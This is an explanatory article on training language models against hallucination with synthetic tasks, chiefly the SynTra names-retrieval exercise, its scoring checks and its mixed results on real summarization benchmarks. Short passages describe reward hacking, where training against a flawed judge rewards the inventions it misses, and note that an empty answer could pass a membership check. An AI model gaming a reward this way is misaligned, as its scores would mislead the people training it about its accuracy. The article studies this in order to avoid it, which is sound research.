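# Synthetic tasks for training language models against hallucination

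## Why hallucination is hard to train against, and what a synthetic task offers

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. The resulting text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call made-up content in a model's output a hallucination, and even the best models produce it. One way to reduce it is to train the model on a synthetic task, an artificial exercise such as picking certain names out of a list. A program generates the prompts, so the designer controls what counts as a correct answer. The exercise has no use in itself, but designers hope that a model that learns to stop inventing names will also invent less when it summarizes a meeting or a visit to the doctor.

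This approach is indirect because training requires judging a very large number of outputs, and judging real summaries reliably is slow and expensive.

### Errors of memory and grounding errors

A model that relies only on what it absorbed in training sometimes gets facts wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after its first round of training.

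A grounding error is a different fault, in which the output departs from information given in the prompt. Such a prompt consists of a context, which is the source material, and a query, which is the question or instruction about it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games were according to the document and answers Paris, it makes a grounding error even though the answer is true, because the document does not support it.

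Terminology varies. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) distinguish parametric from contextual hallucination. Bang and colleagues use the terms extrinsic and intrinsic instead, and they judge extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, not the world. By their definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but does not hallucinate. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, the relevant passage could be anywhere in the training data. The simpler usage counts any made-up falsehood as a hallucination when the prompt supplies no text.

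Grounding errors look like the more tractable problem, because the model is given everything it needs and could in principle avoid all of them. In practice, models still "frequently introduce unsupported information or contradictions" when they summarize a supplied document, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Larger models make fewer of these errors. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn small sets of facts into one or a few sentences. Another model, acting as judge, found unsupported information in under 1 percent of outputs from models with more than 100 billion parameters, and in roughly 4 to 13 percent from the smallest ones. Those texts were very short, though, and a long summary leaves many more chances for errors.

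### What training needs

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that its behavior depends on. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies prompts with a correct answer to each and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The model learns whatever the answers contain, including any invented details, so someone or something has to check them. Developers can pay people to write the answers. They can also have a model write many candidates and keep the best, a procedure called rejection sampling, which requires judging every candidate, including the ones they discard. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for its reasoning model R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the resulting fine-tuning set at about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

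In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of being given them. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek used a version called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares them with one another. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers pass and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25. Each passing answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each failing answer has an advantage of about −0.6 and becomes less likely.

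This training requires scoring many answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training an early version of R1 used 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, over 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million answers to score. DeepSeek could do this because the questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against test cases.

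### Why real summaries resist checking

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2024), which proposed synthetic tasks as a remedy for grounding errors, gives the example of a model that writes of a "fixed liability response" in a meeting summary. The phrase sounds like something an insurer might say, but the model made it up. A checker, meaning a program that decides by fixed rules, would have to pick out this phrase as worth checking and then work out whether it is real. Searching the transcript for the exact words would not be enough, because a good summary is full of wording that nobody used in the meeting, and the phrase could have been a fair label for ten minutes of discussion.

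Narrower rules are possible. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a team that trained a summarizer with a reward based on named entities, such as people and organizations, in the summary and the source. Such a reward can catch an invented attendee, but it would probably miss "fixed liability response", which is not a name. Cruder rules do better than one might expect. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) found that plain word overlap between short hotel blurbs and their source descriptions had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments of hallucination. But negation easily makes word overlap misleading, and a model trained to maximize it could score very well by copying the source.

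People can read for meaning, as the job requires, but they are slow at it. Jones and colleagues base this point on a study of machine translation, and later work on summaries supports it. Finding the relevant evidence in the document takes the most time, according to *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025). In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) timed people verifying single claims in news summaries. They took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole documents and 9 seconds when it pointed to the exact words. At 31 seconds per claim, a person would need about 23 working years to check one claim in each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million answers. Longer sources take even more time to check. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites an earlier project that paid $200 to $250 per book for ten hours of checking, on top of the time it took to read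 the book.

Paying people to check for errors doesn't reliably produce correct judgments either. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 on crowd workers, ran three pilot studies first, and offered a bonus for careful work. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the attention checks. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the passages the workers had marked as errors, slightly over half contained no error.

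Annotators also err in the opposite direction. Under the usual strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, present evidence that people tend to pass a summary when most of its sentences are supported. They looked at summaries that people had passed but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence. A manual review upheld between 50 and 89 percent of those flags, depending on the dataset, though the samples were small, at 10 to 28 sentences each. The share of passed summaries that fell into this group ranged from 2 percent in one dataset to 40 percent in another. Atasoy and colleagues found something similar when they reopened disputed cases in two well-known datasets. Where two models agreed on a label that differed from the original human one, adjudicators sided with the models 71 percent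 of the time in one dataset and 87 percent in the other. The adjudicators had read the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, so those figures are best treated as an upper estimate of how often the human labels were wrong in these cases.

### Judge models

If language models can catch errors that people miss, they are an obvious choice for checking answers. A judge model is a language model that receives the context and another model's answer, and decides whether the context supports the answer. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the judge splits the answer into separate claims, checks each one, and reports the fraction it finds supported, such as 0.9 for nine claims out of ten.

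Jones and colleagues used GPT-4, then a leading model, to judge their final results, but considered it too expensive to use during training. Its judgments also depended on the prompt. Their first prompt produced hallucination rates below 3 percent, which they could see were far too low, so they replaced it with one that instructed GPT-4 to check each piece of information.

Judges have improved since then, but the difficulty remains. The best judge in the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, exactly matched human annotators' scores on a five-point scale for 68 to 70 percent of outputs. They found it "prohibitively expensive at full scale", which was roughly 100,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's 5.3 million. They used a cheaper judge that agreed with people nearly as well. Another candidate, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, would have made the effect they were studying look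 three to four times as large. Some newer judges cut the cost by picking a label from a fixed list instead of writing text, though *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cautions that such a judge can be highly confident while performing barely better than chance.

A judge's mistakes also do more harm in training than in evaluation. If a judge misses a certain kind of invention, an evaluation will report a rate that is somewhat too low. Training will push the model toward that kind of invention, because the model is rewarded for whatever the judge misses. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek saw it happen with learned reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and gave it as a reason for scoring reasoning problems by fixed rules.

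### The hallucination rate, and the case for a narrow task

Jones and colleagues put the problem in a form that makes their way out easy to see. They treat a task, such as writing clinical reports from conversations, as a probability distribution over prompts. They assume that the context always contains everything the model needs. The hallucination rate is then the expected share of outputs with unsupported content:

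hallucination rate = E[1 − h(p, M(p))]

Here p is a prompt from the distribution, M(p) is the model's output, and h is 1 if the prompt supports everything in the output and 0 otherwise. E is the average over prompts and over the randomness in how the model picks its words. The paper's printed definition leaves out the "1 −", so a model that never invented anything would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent, and minimizing the formula would train a model to hallucinate more. This is clearly a slip, since the paper's results treat lower rates as better.

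An output counts toward the hallucination rate if it contains even one invented detail. If summaries make 20 claims each, and every claim has an independent 1 percent chance of being unsupported, about 18 percent of the summaries will contain a hallucination.

On real tasks, the only obstacle is that nobody can compute h efficiently. The usual response is to keep the broad range of tasks and replace h with an approximation, such as a judge model or a comparison with a reference summary. Jones and colleagues object that an approximation may fail to capture hallucination and may still be too inefficient to train against. They instead keep h and narrow the set of prompts until a short program can compute it. If the context is a list of random names and the query asks for those that start with a certain letter, then any name in the answer that is not on the list is made up. The program doesn't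 have to interpret paraphrases or judge ambiguous phrases, so it measures the true hallucination rate on that narrow task exactly.

The model must hallucinate often on a task of this kind, and checking its answers must be automatic and take little compute. If a model answered every prompt faithfully, all the answers in a group would earn the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and there would be no signal for updating the weights. The failures must also be made-up details, not just any errors. Training on a task that the model merely gets wrong would make it better at that task, with no particular reason to expect fewer made-up details elsewhere. An automatic check makes training feasible because a program can look up names in a list millions of times with very little compute and apply the same rule to every answer.

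The drawback is that nobody wants the synthetic task itself. Jones and colleagues call the step from the synthetic task to real work "lossy" and compare it with training on human demonstrations or preferences. Training on human data avoids this step and may generalize more broadly, but good demonstrations are expensive, and the objective that a developer derives from them can still be wrong.

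## The names retrieval task, step by step

Jones and colleagues call their list exercise names retrieval. They had a program generate 100,000 prompts for training and a separate 1,000 for testing.

### Building a prompt

The program takes the 50,000 most common first and last names in the United States from a public dataset. For each prompt, it picks 100 first names and 100 last names at random and pairs them into a list of 100 full names. Many of these look odd because a first name ranked 40,000th is as likely to be picked as Mary.

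The oddness of the names helps, because a model can answer questions about famous names partly from memory. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of US presidents to put in order. In 85 percent of trials with 40 names, the model added presidents who were not on the list. With 43 names it did so in 95 percent, although the only presidents left to add were Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whom the researchers had left out because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 was probably reciting a sequence it had learned in training, which a model can't do with a list of random pairs. Random pairing also makes answers safe to check. If the dataset supplies 50,000 names of each kind, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a made-up name has almost no chance of being on the list.

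The program then picks a letter at random from those that start at least one first name on the list. Otherwise, the only correct answer to some prompts would be an empty one. The query is to "List the first 5 names where the first name starts with" that letter, in their original order, and to give both first and last names. If fewer than five names match, the model should return all of them, again in order.

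These clauses are meant to leave exactly one correct answer. Suppose nine of the 100 first names start with E. A request for "five names that start with E" would have 126 correct selections, each with 120 possible orders, for a total of 15,120 correct answers. Asking for the first five leaves one selection, and asking for them in order leaves one arrangement. The clause about both names rules out giving only a first name, such as "Edith". The last clause covers lists with fewer than five matching names, where a plain request for five would have no truthful answer.

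A single correct answer matters because Jones and colleagues train with gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change. The probability that a model assigns to one particular text changes smoothly, but a yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer doesn't. With 15,120 correct answers, they would have had to average over all of them, or pick one arbitrarily and penalize the model for giving any of the others. They point out that methods that don't use such gradients could train directly on whether an answer contains an unlisted name. Reinforcement learning can also do this.

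Jones and colleagues describe the unique answer as a comma-separated list and note that no correct answer on this task contains a line break, but the prompt they print contains no instruction to use commas. A model that put the right five names on separate lines would follow the printed instructions and still fail a strict comparison, unless the program reformatted the answer first. Jones and colleagues don't report whether it did.

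### Exact match and the membership check

Jones and colleagues score answers in two ways. Exact match asks whether the answer equals the one correct string. The membership check asks whether every name in the answer occurs on the list. A list of ten names is enough to show how differently they behave:

Marcus Webb, Elena Ortiz, Dwayne Pruitt, Edith Calloway, Tanya Erickson, Ezra Lindqvist, Joan Whitaker, Priya Nolan, Carl Estrada, Hugh Banner

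The query is for the first five names where the first name starts with E, or all of them if there are fewer. Only three qualify.

| Answer | What is wrong with it | Exact match | Membership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Ortiz, Edith Calloway, Ezra Lindqvist | Nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Elena Ortiz, Edith Calloway, Ezra Lindqvist, Elaine Porter | An invented name | Fail | Fail |
| Elena Ortiz, Edith Lindqvist, Ezra Calloway | Recombined first and last names | Fail | Fail |
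| Elena Ortiz, Edith Calloway, Ezra Lindquist | A miscopied letter | Fail | Fail |
| Elena Ortiz, Ezra Lindqvist | An omitted name | Fail | Pass |
| Ezra Lindqvist, Elena Ortiz, Edith Calloway | The wrong order | Fail | Pass |
| Elena Ortiz, Edith Calloway, Ezra Lindqvist, Tanya Erickson | A listed name that does not qualify | Fail | Pass |
| (an empty answer) | Everything omitted | Fail | Pass |

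Exact match fails every answer but the correct one, including four that contain no made-up name, so a model could fail it every time without inventing anyone. The membership check ignores omissions and order, which is right for a measure of hallucination, but it also passes an empty answer and would pass a copy of the whole list. A model trained on the membership check alone could score perfectly by writing nothing. Exact match is the safer training target because it fails such answers, but the membership check is the better measure of whether the model makes things up.

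The program catches recombined names only if it looks up whole names. If it searched for each word separately, it would find "Edith" and "Lindqvist" and accept the name of a person who does not exist. Partial recombination is easy to miss in the same way. In Jones and colleagues' example, the list contains Elis Smith, Joe James and Ella Towns, and the invented name is Elanor James, which uses Joe James's surname.

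Jones and colleagues count a name as a hallucination only if it is not on the list, so by their definition including Tanya Erickson is a filtering mistake. In real work, though, a real name in the wrong place can be a serious grounding error. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) gives an example from public meetings, where a language model had to name the speaker of each passage. The paper reports that when the model's answer differed completely from the name the researchers compared it with, the model's name occurred elsewhere in the same transcript 86 percent of the time. Checking only whether a name occurs in the transcript would pass all of those answers, although each may attribute a passage to someone who didn't say it.

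The same gap appears when models extract items from documents. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked models to list at least a stated number of items from documents that contained fewer. One email contained a single request, but the instructions called for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, an ordinary remark from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". All three entries occur in the email, so the answer passes a membership check. Across eight models, just under half of the surplus entries passed a check of this kind.

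The names task avoids most of this trouble because its context contains only names, with no claims about them. If an answer includes a listed name, only the name's initial or its place in the order can be wrong, and a program can check both. If the context also said who did what, looking up the names would not be enough to check an answer.

### How often the models failed

Jones and colleagues tried the task on Vicuna 1.1 and Orca, two openly documented 2023 models that derive from Meta's Llama and have 13 billion parameters each. On the 1,000 test prompts, each model gave the exactly correct answer less than 1 percent of the time and kept to names on the list less than 17 percent of the time.

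The membership figure is the relevant one for hallucination. More than four in five answers contained at least one name that was not on the list, even though Jones and colleagues told the models to answer "using only the provided context" in the system message, a standing instruction placed before every prompt. They included that instruction so that they would not credit training with an improvement that a better prompt could have produced.

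I would be natural to picture these failures as invented people, but some of them may be slips of the pen.

A rare surname can take several tokens to spell, and the models picked each token with some randomness. If five names take seven tokens each, and the model copies each token correctly 98 percent of the time, only about half of its answers will be free of copying errors. The membership check counts "Lindquist" for "Lindqvist" as the same failure as an invented person. Jones and colleagues also don't describe how their program splits an answer into names. If it counted an opening such as "Here are the names" as a name, the failure rate would be too high. They print no sample of real answers, so the size of either effect is unknown.

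Some later models do much better on a similar exercise. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also gave models the names of all 43 presidents and asked for those whose first names start with A, B or C, in order of office. Eight presidents qualify, and GPT-4.1 picked exactly those eight in 2 of 100 trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 81 trials, and in 99 when it could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5 got all 100 right, so it had no room to improve on this exercise.

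GPT-4.1's score looks as bad as Vicuna's, but it made different errors, mostly adding presidents whose surnames start with B, such as Biden and Bush. These names were on the list, so they would have passed the membership check. A model can therefore fail exact match 98 percent of the time while inventing very few names, which makes a failure rate hard to interpret without knowing which check was used.

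### Why a model might invent a name

Jones and colleagues did not test why Vicuna and Orca invented names. The design of the prompt suggests several possible causes. Later experiments provide evidence about each of them, but none used the names task.

The query asks for five names even when fewer exist. If 23 of the 26 letters start at least one of the 100 first names, those letters average 4.3 names each. Common initials such as J and M have more than that, which leaves fewer for the rest, so probably more than half of the prompts ask for more names than exist. The last clause permits a shorter answer, but a model may still give five names.

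Models do this when they answer from memory. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) had models complete lists of 25 items, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. When they ran out of correct items, small models tended to repeat themselves, while larger ones tended to invent items. Further training to follow instructions also made most models repeat less and invent more. Vicuna and Orca had both had this kind of training.

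The experiments by Barali and Paudel come closer to the names task, because the items are in the prompt. Without a stated number, 34.5 percent of the models' lists were too long. A stated minimum raised this to 55.4 percent. Barali and Paudel then added an instruction to list all available items if the document contained fewer, which nearly matches the last clause of the names prompt. The share of overlong lists fell to about 31 percent, but the models also missed more of the true items, 24 percent instead of 17. The stated minimum had its weakest effect on lists of people, adding only 0.07 entries on average. On this evidence, the number five in the names prompt should do little harm, at least with models of 2026.

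Weaker models may not use the option that the clause gives them. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed models a social media post with 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked what people were saying. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2 percent of trials when it could reply in prose, and in every trial when it had to fill in a form with required fields. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", it never invented one. Nine smaller open-weight models had the same option and still invented answers in 60 to 100 percent of trials. Phi-4, which at 14 billion parameters is the closest in size to Vicuna and Orca, did so in 98 percent. It seems quite possible that Vicuna and Orca ignored the last clause too.

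Recombination is another possible explanation. To copy "Edith Calloway", a model has to keep the two words together and separate from 99 other pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of pairs in sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They swapped parts of a model's internal state between prompts and observed how the answer changed. Earlier work had found that with two or three pairs, models look up the answer mainly by its position in the text. With 20 pairs, the position signal remained precise at both ends of the list, but in the middle it often pointed to a neighboring pair. This is only indirect support for the idea that Vicuna and Orca mixed up surnames, because models compensate with other signals, such as the paired word itself, and copying two adjacent words is easier than working out who loves pie.

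The length of the list could make all of this worse. When GPT-4.1 sorted presidents, it left none out of lists of up to ten names, but it dropped at least one in more than half of the trials with 25 or 30 names, and the names task uses 100. Leaving names out is different from inventing them, though. GPT-4.1 did add unlisted presidents to its longest lists, but they probably came from memory, which cannot explain invented names on a random list.

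It would be easy to find out which of these causes matters, because the program has complete information about each prompt. One could compare prompts that have five qualifying names with prompts that have fewer, or shorten the list to ten names. One could also count how many of the invented names combine a first name and a surname from the list, and how many are one letter away from a correct name.

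The answer would affect what the task can teach. If a model pads its output, it has to learn to stop when the source runs out, which a summarizer also has to do. Misspelled rare surnames would instead require the model to copy more carefully, and it is much less clear why that would prevent a phrase like "fixed liability response".

### The tasks that Jones and colleagues dropped

Before settling on names, Jones and colleagues tried two other exercises: reversing the words of a sentence, and splicing two sentences by taking words from each in turn. Both are trivial to generate and check, and each has a single correct answer, but the models did badly on both.

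However, the models' mistakes often didn't involve making anything up. For example, the correct splice of "The cat sat down" and "Dogs bark at night" is "The Dogs cat bark sat at down night". Jones and colleagues found that models frequently just wrote one sentence after the other, which here gives "The cat sat down Dogs bark at night". This answer fails exact match but passes a check that every word comes from the prompt.

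Models often fail at splicing, and their answers are easy to check, but the task does not meet the third requirement, that the failures be hallucinations. Jones and colleagues leave this requirement implicit. A designer who overlooked it would have kept the task and trained the model to follow the rules of a word puzzle.

Jones and colleagues applied this requirement by reading the outputs and comparing them with what they call their "intuitive definition of hallucination". They give no figures for either task. A designer could apply it more systematically by scoring the same answers with both exact match and a membership check. If nearly all answers fail exact match but pass the membership check, the model is making mistakes without making anything up. Splicing and GPT-4.1's attempts to pick out presidents by their initials would probably both show this pattern. Names retrieval does not,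 because more than 83 percent of answers also failed the membership check, although miscopied surnames may account for some of those failures.

Jones and colleagues searched only briefly for a task and tried no others once they had names retrieval. They think other tasks would probably bring larger gains.

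## What training on the names task did to real summaries

Jones and colleagues tested whether training a model on lists of names changes what it does with real documents. They released the paper in November 2023 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their method, SynTra (short for "synthetic transfer"), made Orca clearly better at writing clinical notes. Most of the other gains are small enough to be chance, and one version of the training made Orca worse at real tasks even though Orca became better at picking out names.

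### Two ways to train on the same answers

Each names prompt has one correct answer, and SynTra trains the model to make that answer more probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

Each term depends on the prompt and on the correct tokens that come before. If the answer begins with "Elena Ortiz", training raises the probability of "Elena" at the start and of "Ortiz" after "Elena". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so other surnames become less likely, whether or not they are on the list. The model is trained once on each of 100,000 examples.

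This trains for exact match, but Jones and colleagues found that the trained models also gave fewer names that were not on the list.

Jones and colleagues compared two ways of changing the model. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 13 billion weights, while prefix-tuning leaves the weights alone and extends the system message. A language model converts every token into a vector, which in these models is a row of 5,120 numbers, and computes with these vectors. For prefix-tuning, the researchers inserted ten more vectors after those of the written system message. These started as copies of the vector for a blank space, and gradient descent then adjusted their 51,200 numbers, about one for every 250,000 weights in the model. The added vectors act like an extra instruction, but nobody can read it because the vectors need not match any words.

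Jones and colleagues expected the learned vectors to work as "high-level instructions" that would carry over to other tasks better than changes throughout the network. This makes some sense, because ten vectors can store little detail about name lists.

### Keeping the rest of the model as it was

Training a model on 100,000 name lists can teach it things its trainers didn't intend. No correct answer on the names task contains a line break, so a model could learn that line breaks are a sign of error. It might then struggle to write a clinical note that needs four headed sections. Jones and colleagues call features "spurious attributes" if they occur only in wrong answers on the synthetic task but are harmless or even necessary elsewhere.

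As a safeguard, they replaced half of the names prompts with 50,000 reference prompts from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions. Half of the reference prompts also asked the model to explain its reasoning or think step by step, which made the outputs more varied. Training on these prompts involves no correct answers. It penalizes the model for departing from its own earlier behavior, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new models assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The full loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a weighted sum:

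loss = α × (loss on names) + (1 − α) × (departure from the old model on reference prompts)

α was 0.5 in the runs with reference data. For the runs on names alone, the main text gives α as 0, which would mean ignoring the names. An appendix to the conference version gives it as 1, which must be right, since those runs changed the models a great deal.

The old model presumably hallucinated on some of the reference prompts too, so with this safeguard the loss rewards the model in training for continuing to hallucinate on them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude from their results that it was not a problem in practice.

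### What happened on real tasks

The first real task used 1,000 questions from MS MARCO that people had typed into the search engine Bing, each with ten retrieved passages. The second used 852 questions about meetings from QMSum. The model saw only the transcript lines that the dataset marks as relevant, so the task was easier than summarizing a whole meeting. For the third, ACI-Bench, the model turned each of 207 conversations between doctors and patients into a clinical note. GPT-4 then listed any unsupported passages in each output and scored the output from 0 to 10, with any score below 10 counted as a hallucination.

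These are the resulting hallucination rates, in percent:

| Model and training | MS MARCO | QMSum | ACI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Learned vectors, names only | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Learned vectors, names and reference data | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| All weights, names only | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| All weights, names and reference data | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
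| Vicuna, original | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Learned vectors, names only | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Learned vectors, names and reference data | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| All weights, names only | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights, names and reference data | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

In the main result, learned vectors trained with reference data lowered Orca's average hallucination rate from 25.8 to 18.3 percent and Vicuna's from 35.9 to 33.4 percent. Most of Orca's improvement came from ACI-Bench, where the rate fell by 18.4 points (the paper's text gives 16). On the other two tasks it fell by about 2 points each. The average gives each task equal weight, although ACI-Bench supplied only a tenth of the prompts. With every prompt weighted equally, Orca's rate would fall from 18.1 to 14.5 percent and Vicuna's from 30.8 to 30.0 percent.

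Some of these differences could easily be noise. The margins that Jones and colleagues report match one standard error, and a difference usually has to be about twice its own standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. With learned vectors and reference data, Orca's gain on ACI-Bench is nearly four times its standard error, but the other five changes are all less than twice theirs. Each model worked on the same prompts before and after training, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more sensitive, but Jones and colleagues did not publish one.

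One of those five changes was an increase, with Vicuna's rate on QMSum rising from 31.4 to 33.3 percent. This seems to contradict the introduction's claim that optimizing the system message "consistently reduces hallucination". Jones and colleagues also write that SynTra can reduce hallucination for every task and model. That is true only if one chooses the training method after seeing the results, using full fine-tuning for Vicuna on QMSum and learned vectors for Vicuna on ACI-Bench.

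Full fine-tuning did better than the learned vectors on the names task, but it raised Orca's average hallucination rate on real tasks to more than 31 percent. Choosing a method by its score on the synthetic task alone would therefore have made real summaries worse. The increase was far larger than chance would explain. Even with reference data, Orca's rates on MS MARCO and QMSum rose by more than four times the standard error.

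On Vicuna, the case for learned vectors is much weaker. With reference data the two methods were almost level, at 33.4 and 33.7 percent. If every prompt counted equally, full fine-tuning would be ahead, at 27.5 percent against 30.0. The comparison also somewhat favoured the vectors. Jones and colleagues chose the number of vectors and the learning rate by measuring Orca's hallucination rate on separate MS MARCO questions, but copied the settings for full fine-tuning from Vicuna's developers. Real questions therefore played a small part in shaping the method, although the abstract describes the names task as the only supervision. Jones and colleagues expect that tuning the settings on Vicuna as well would have brought further gains, but they lacked the computing power.

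### Do accidental features explain the harm?

Jones and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning picked up more of the accidental features of the names task than the ten vectors did. To test this, they measured how often outputs contained a line break. They say that losing line breaks could do damage because a model might write "The items are:" and then stop instead of starting a new line.

Line breaks did become less common after training on names alone. Originally 88.4 percent of Orca's clinical notes had them, but after full fine-tuning on names alone only 16.9 percent did. Adding reference data brought the figure back to 77.8 percent. With learned vectors, the share of Vicuna's notes with line breaks fell from 83.1 percent to 28.5 percent on names alone, and was 57.0 percent with reference data. Vicuna's hallucination rate on those notes rose from 50.2 to 83.1 percent on names alone,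 but was 42.3 percent with reference data.

Orca fits this account much less well. With learned vectors, the share of its clinical notes with line breaks hardly changed, yet reference data lowered its hallucination rate on those notes from 44.8 to 28.6 percent. Nearly all of the paper's most convincing gain therefore depends on the reference data, and line breaks cannot explain why. The fully fine-tuned Orca is just as puzzling. Trained on names alone, it lost most of the line breaks in its notes and hallucinated about as often as before. With reference data it regained most of them, but its hallucination rate on QMSum was even higher, at 28.0 percent instead of 24.8.

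Jones and colleagues chose line breaks because they are easy to count, and treat them as a stand-in for accidental features that are harder to foresee. Some other feature may well have caused the damage. For instance, the correct answers on the names task are all short lists copied from the prompt, and a model could learn to answer everything that way. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, saw something similar in early experiments, where models rewarded only for correct short answers tended to copy phrases from the context and lost their ability to write long answers. But nobody has shown which feature, if any, was responsible in Orca's case.

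Fine-tuning on artificial retrieval does not always cause harm. According to *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (2024), training on made-up pairs of keys and values avoided the increase in hallucination that came with other long-document datasets. That finding concerns factual questions answered from memory, so it does not contradict the result for Orca's summaries.

### Did the models just write less?

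A model can easily hallucinate less by leaving things out. To see whether this had happened, Jones and colleagues ran the clinical notes through a Microsoft service that picks out medical terms and quantities, which they call entities. An entity is grounded if it also occurs in the prompt and ungrounded otherwise. The table gives the average number of each per note, with GPT-4's hallucination rate for comparison.

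| Model and training | Ungrounded | Grounded | Ungrounded share | GPT-4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 9.9 | 17.2 | 37% | 47.0% |
| Learned vectors, names only | 7.8 | 16.0 | 33% | 44.8% |
| Learned vectors, names and reference data | 8.0 | 16.9 | 32% | 28.6% |
| All weights, names only | 2.0 | 5.8 | 26% | 45.4% |
| All weights, names and reference data | 6.3 | 15.1 | 29% | 47.0% |
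| Vicuna, original | 9.4 | 17.6 | 35% | 50.2% |
| Learned vectors, names only | 4.7 | 11.2 | 30% | 83.1% |
| Learned vectors, names and reference data | 6.3 | 15.0 | 30% | 42.3% |
| All weights, names only | 1.4 | 0.2 | 88% | 66.3% |
| All weights, names and reference data | 5.3 | 14.5 | 27% | 50.5% |

For Orca with learned vectors and reference data, the answer is reassuring. It kept almost all of its grounded entities and dropped about a fifth of the ungrounded ones. Vicuna dropped about a third of its ungrounded entities but also 15 percent of the grounded ones, so it did write less to some extent. (The text gives the reduction in ungrounded entities as 36.5 percent, while the table in the paper has 32.3.)

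After full fine-tuning on the names task alone, Vicuna wrote notes with an average of only 0.2 grounded entities, so they contained almost nothing about the patient that the conversation supported. In the conference version, Jones and colleagues warn against using this variant at all.

Entity counts are a crude measure of hallucination. The service can find "rib" in "prescribe", and a note that says "hypertension" where the patient said "high blood pressure" would presumably be counted as having an ungrounded entity. The original Orca averaged about ten ungrounded entities per note, yet GPT-4 found nothing wrong with more than half of its notes, so many of those entities were probably not hallucinations.

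A bigger worry is that the entity counts and GPT-4's judgments sometimes conflict on whether training helped. When Jones and colleagues fine-tuned all of Orca's weights with reference data, ungrounded entities fell by more than a third, but the hallucination rate judged by GPT-4 did not change. When they trained Vicuna's vectors on names alone, ungrounded entities fell by half, but GPT-4's rate rose by 33 points. Based on the entity counts, one might even prefer full fine-tuning with reference data to the learned vectors for both models. Jones and colleagues reject this in a footnote to the conference version, arguing that the fine-tuned Vicuna also removes many grounded entities. But with reference data it lost 17.6 percent of them, only slightly more than the 14.8 percent lost with the learned vectors.

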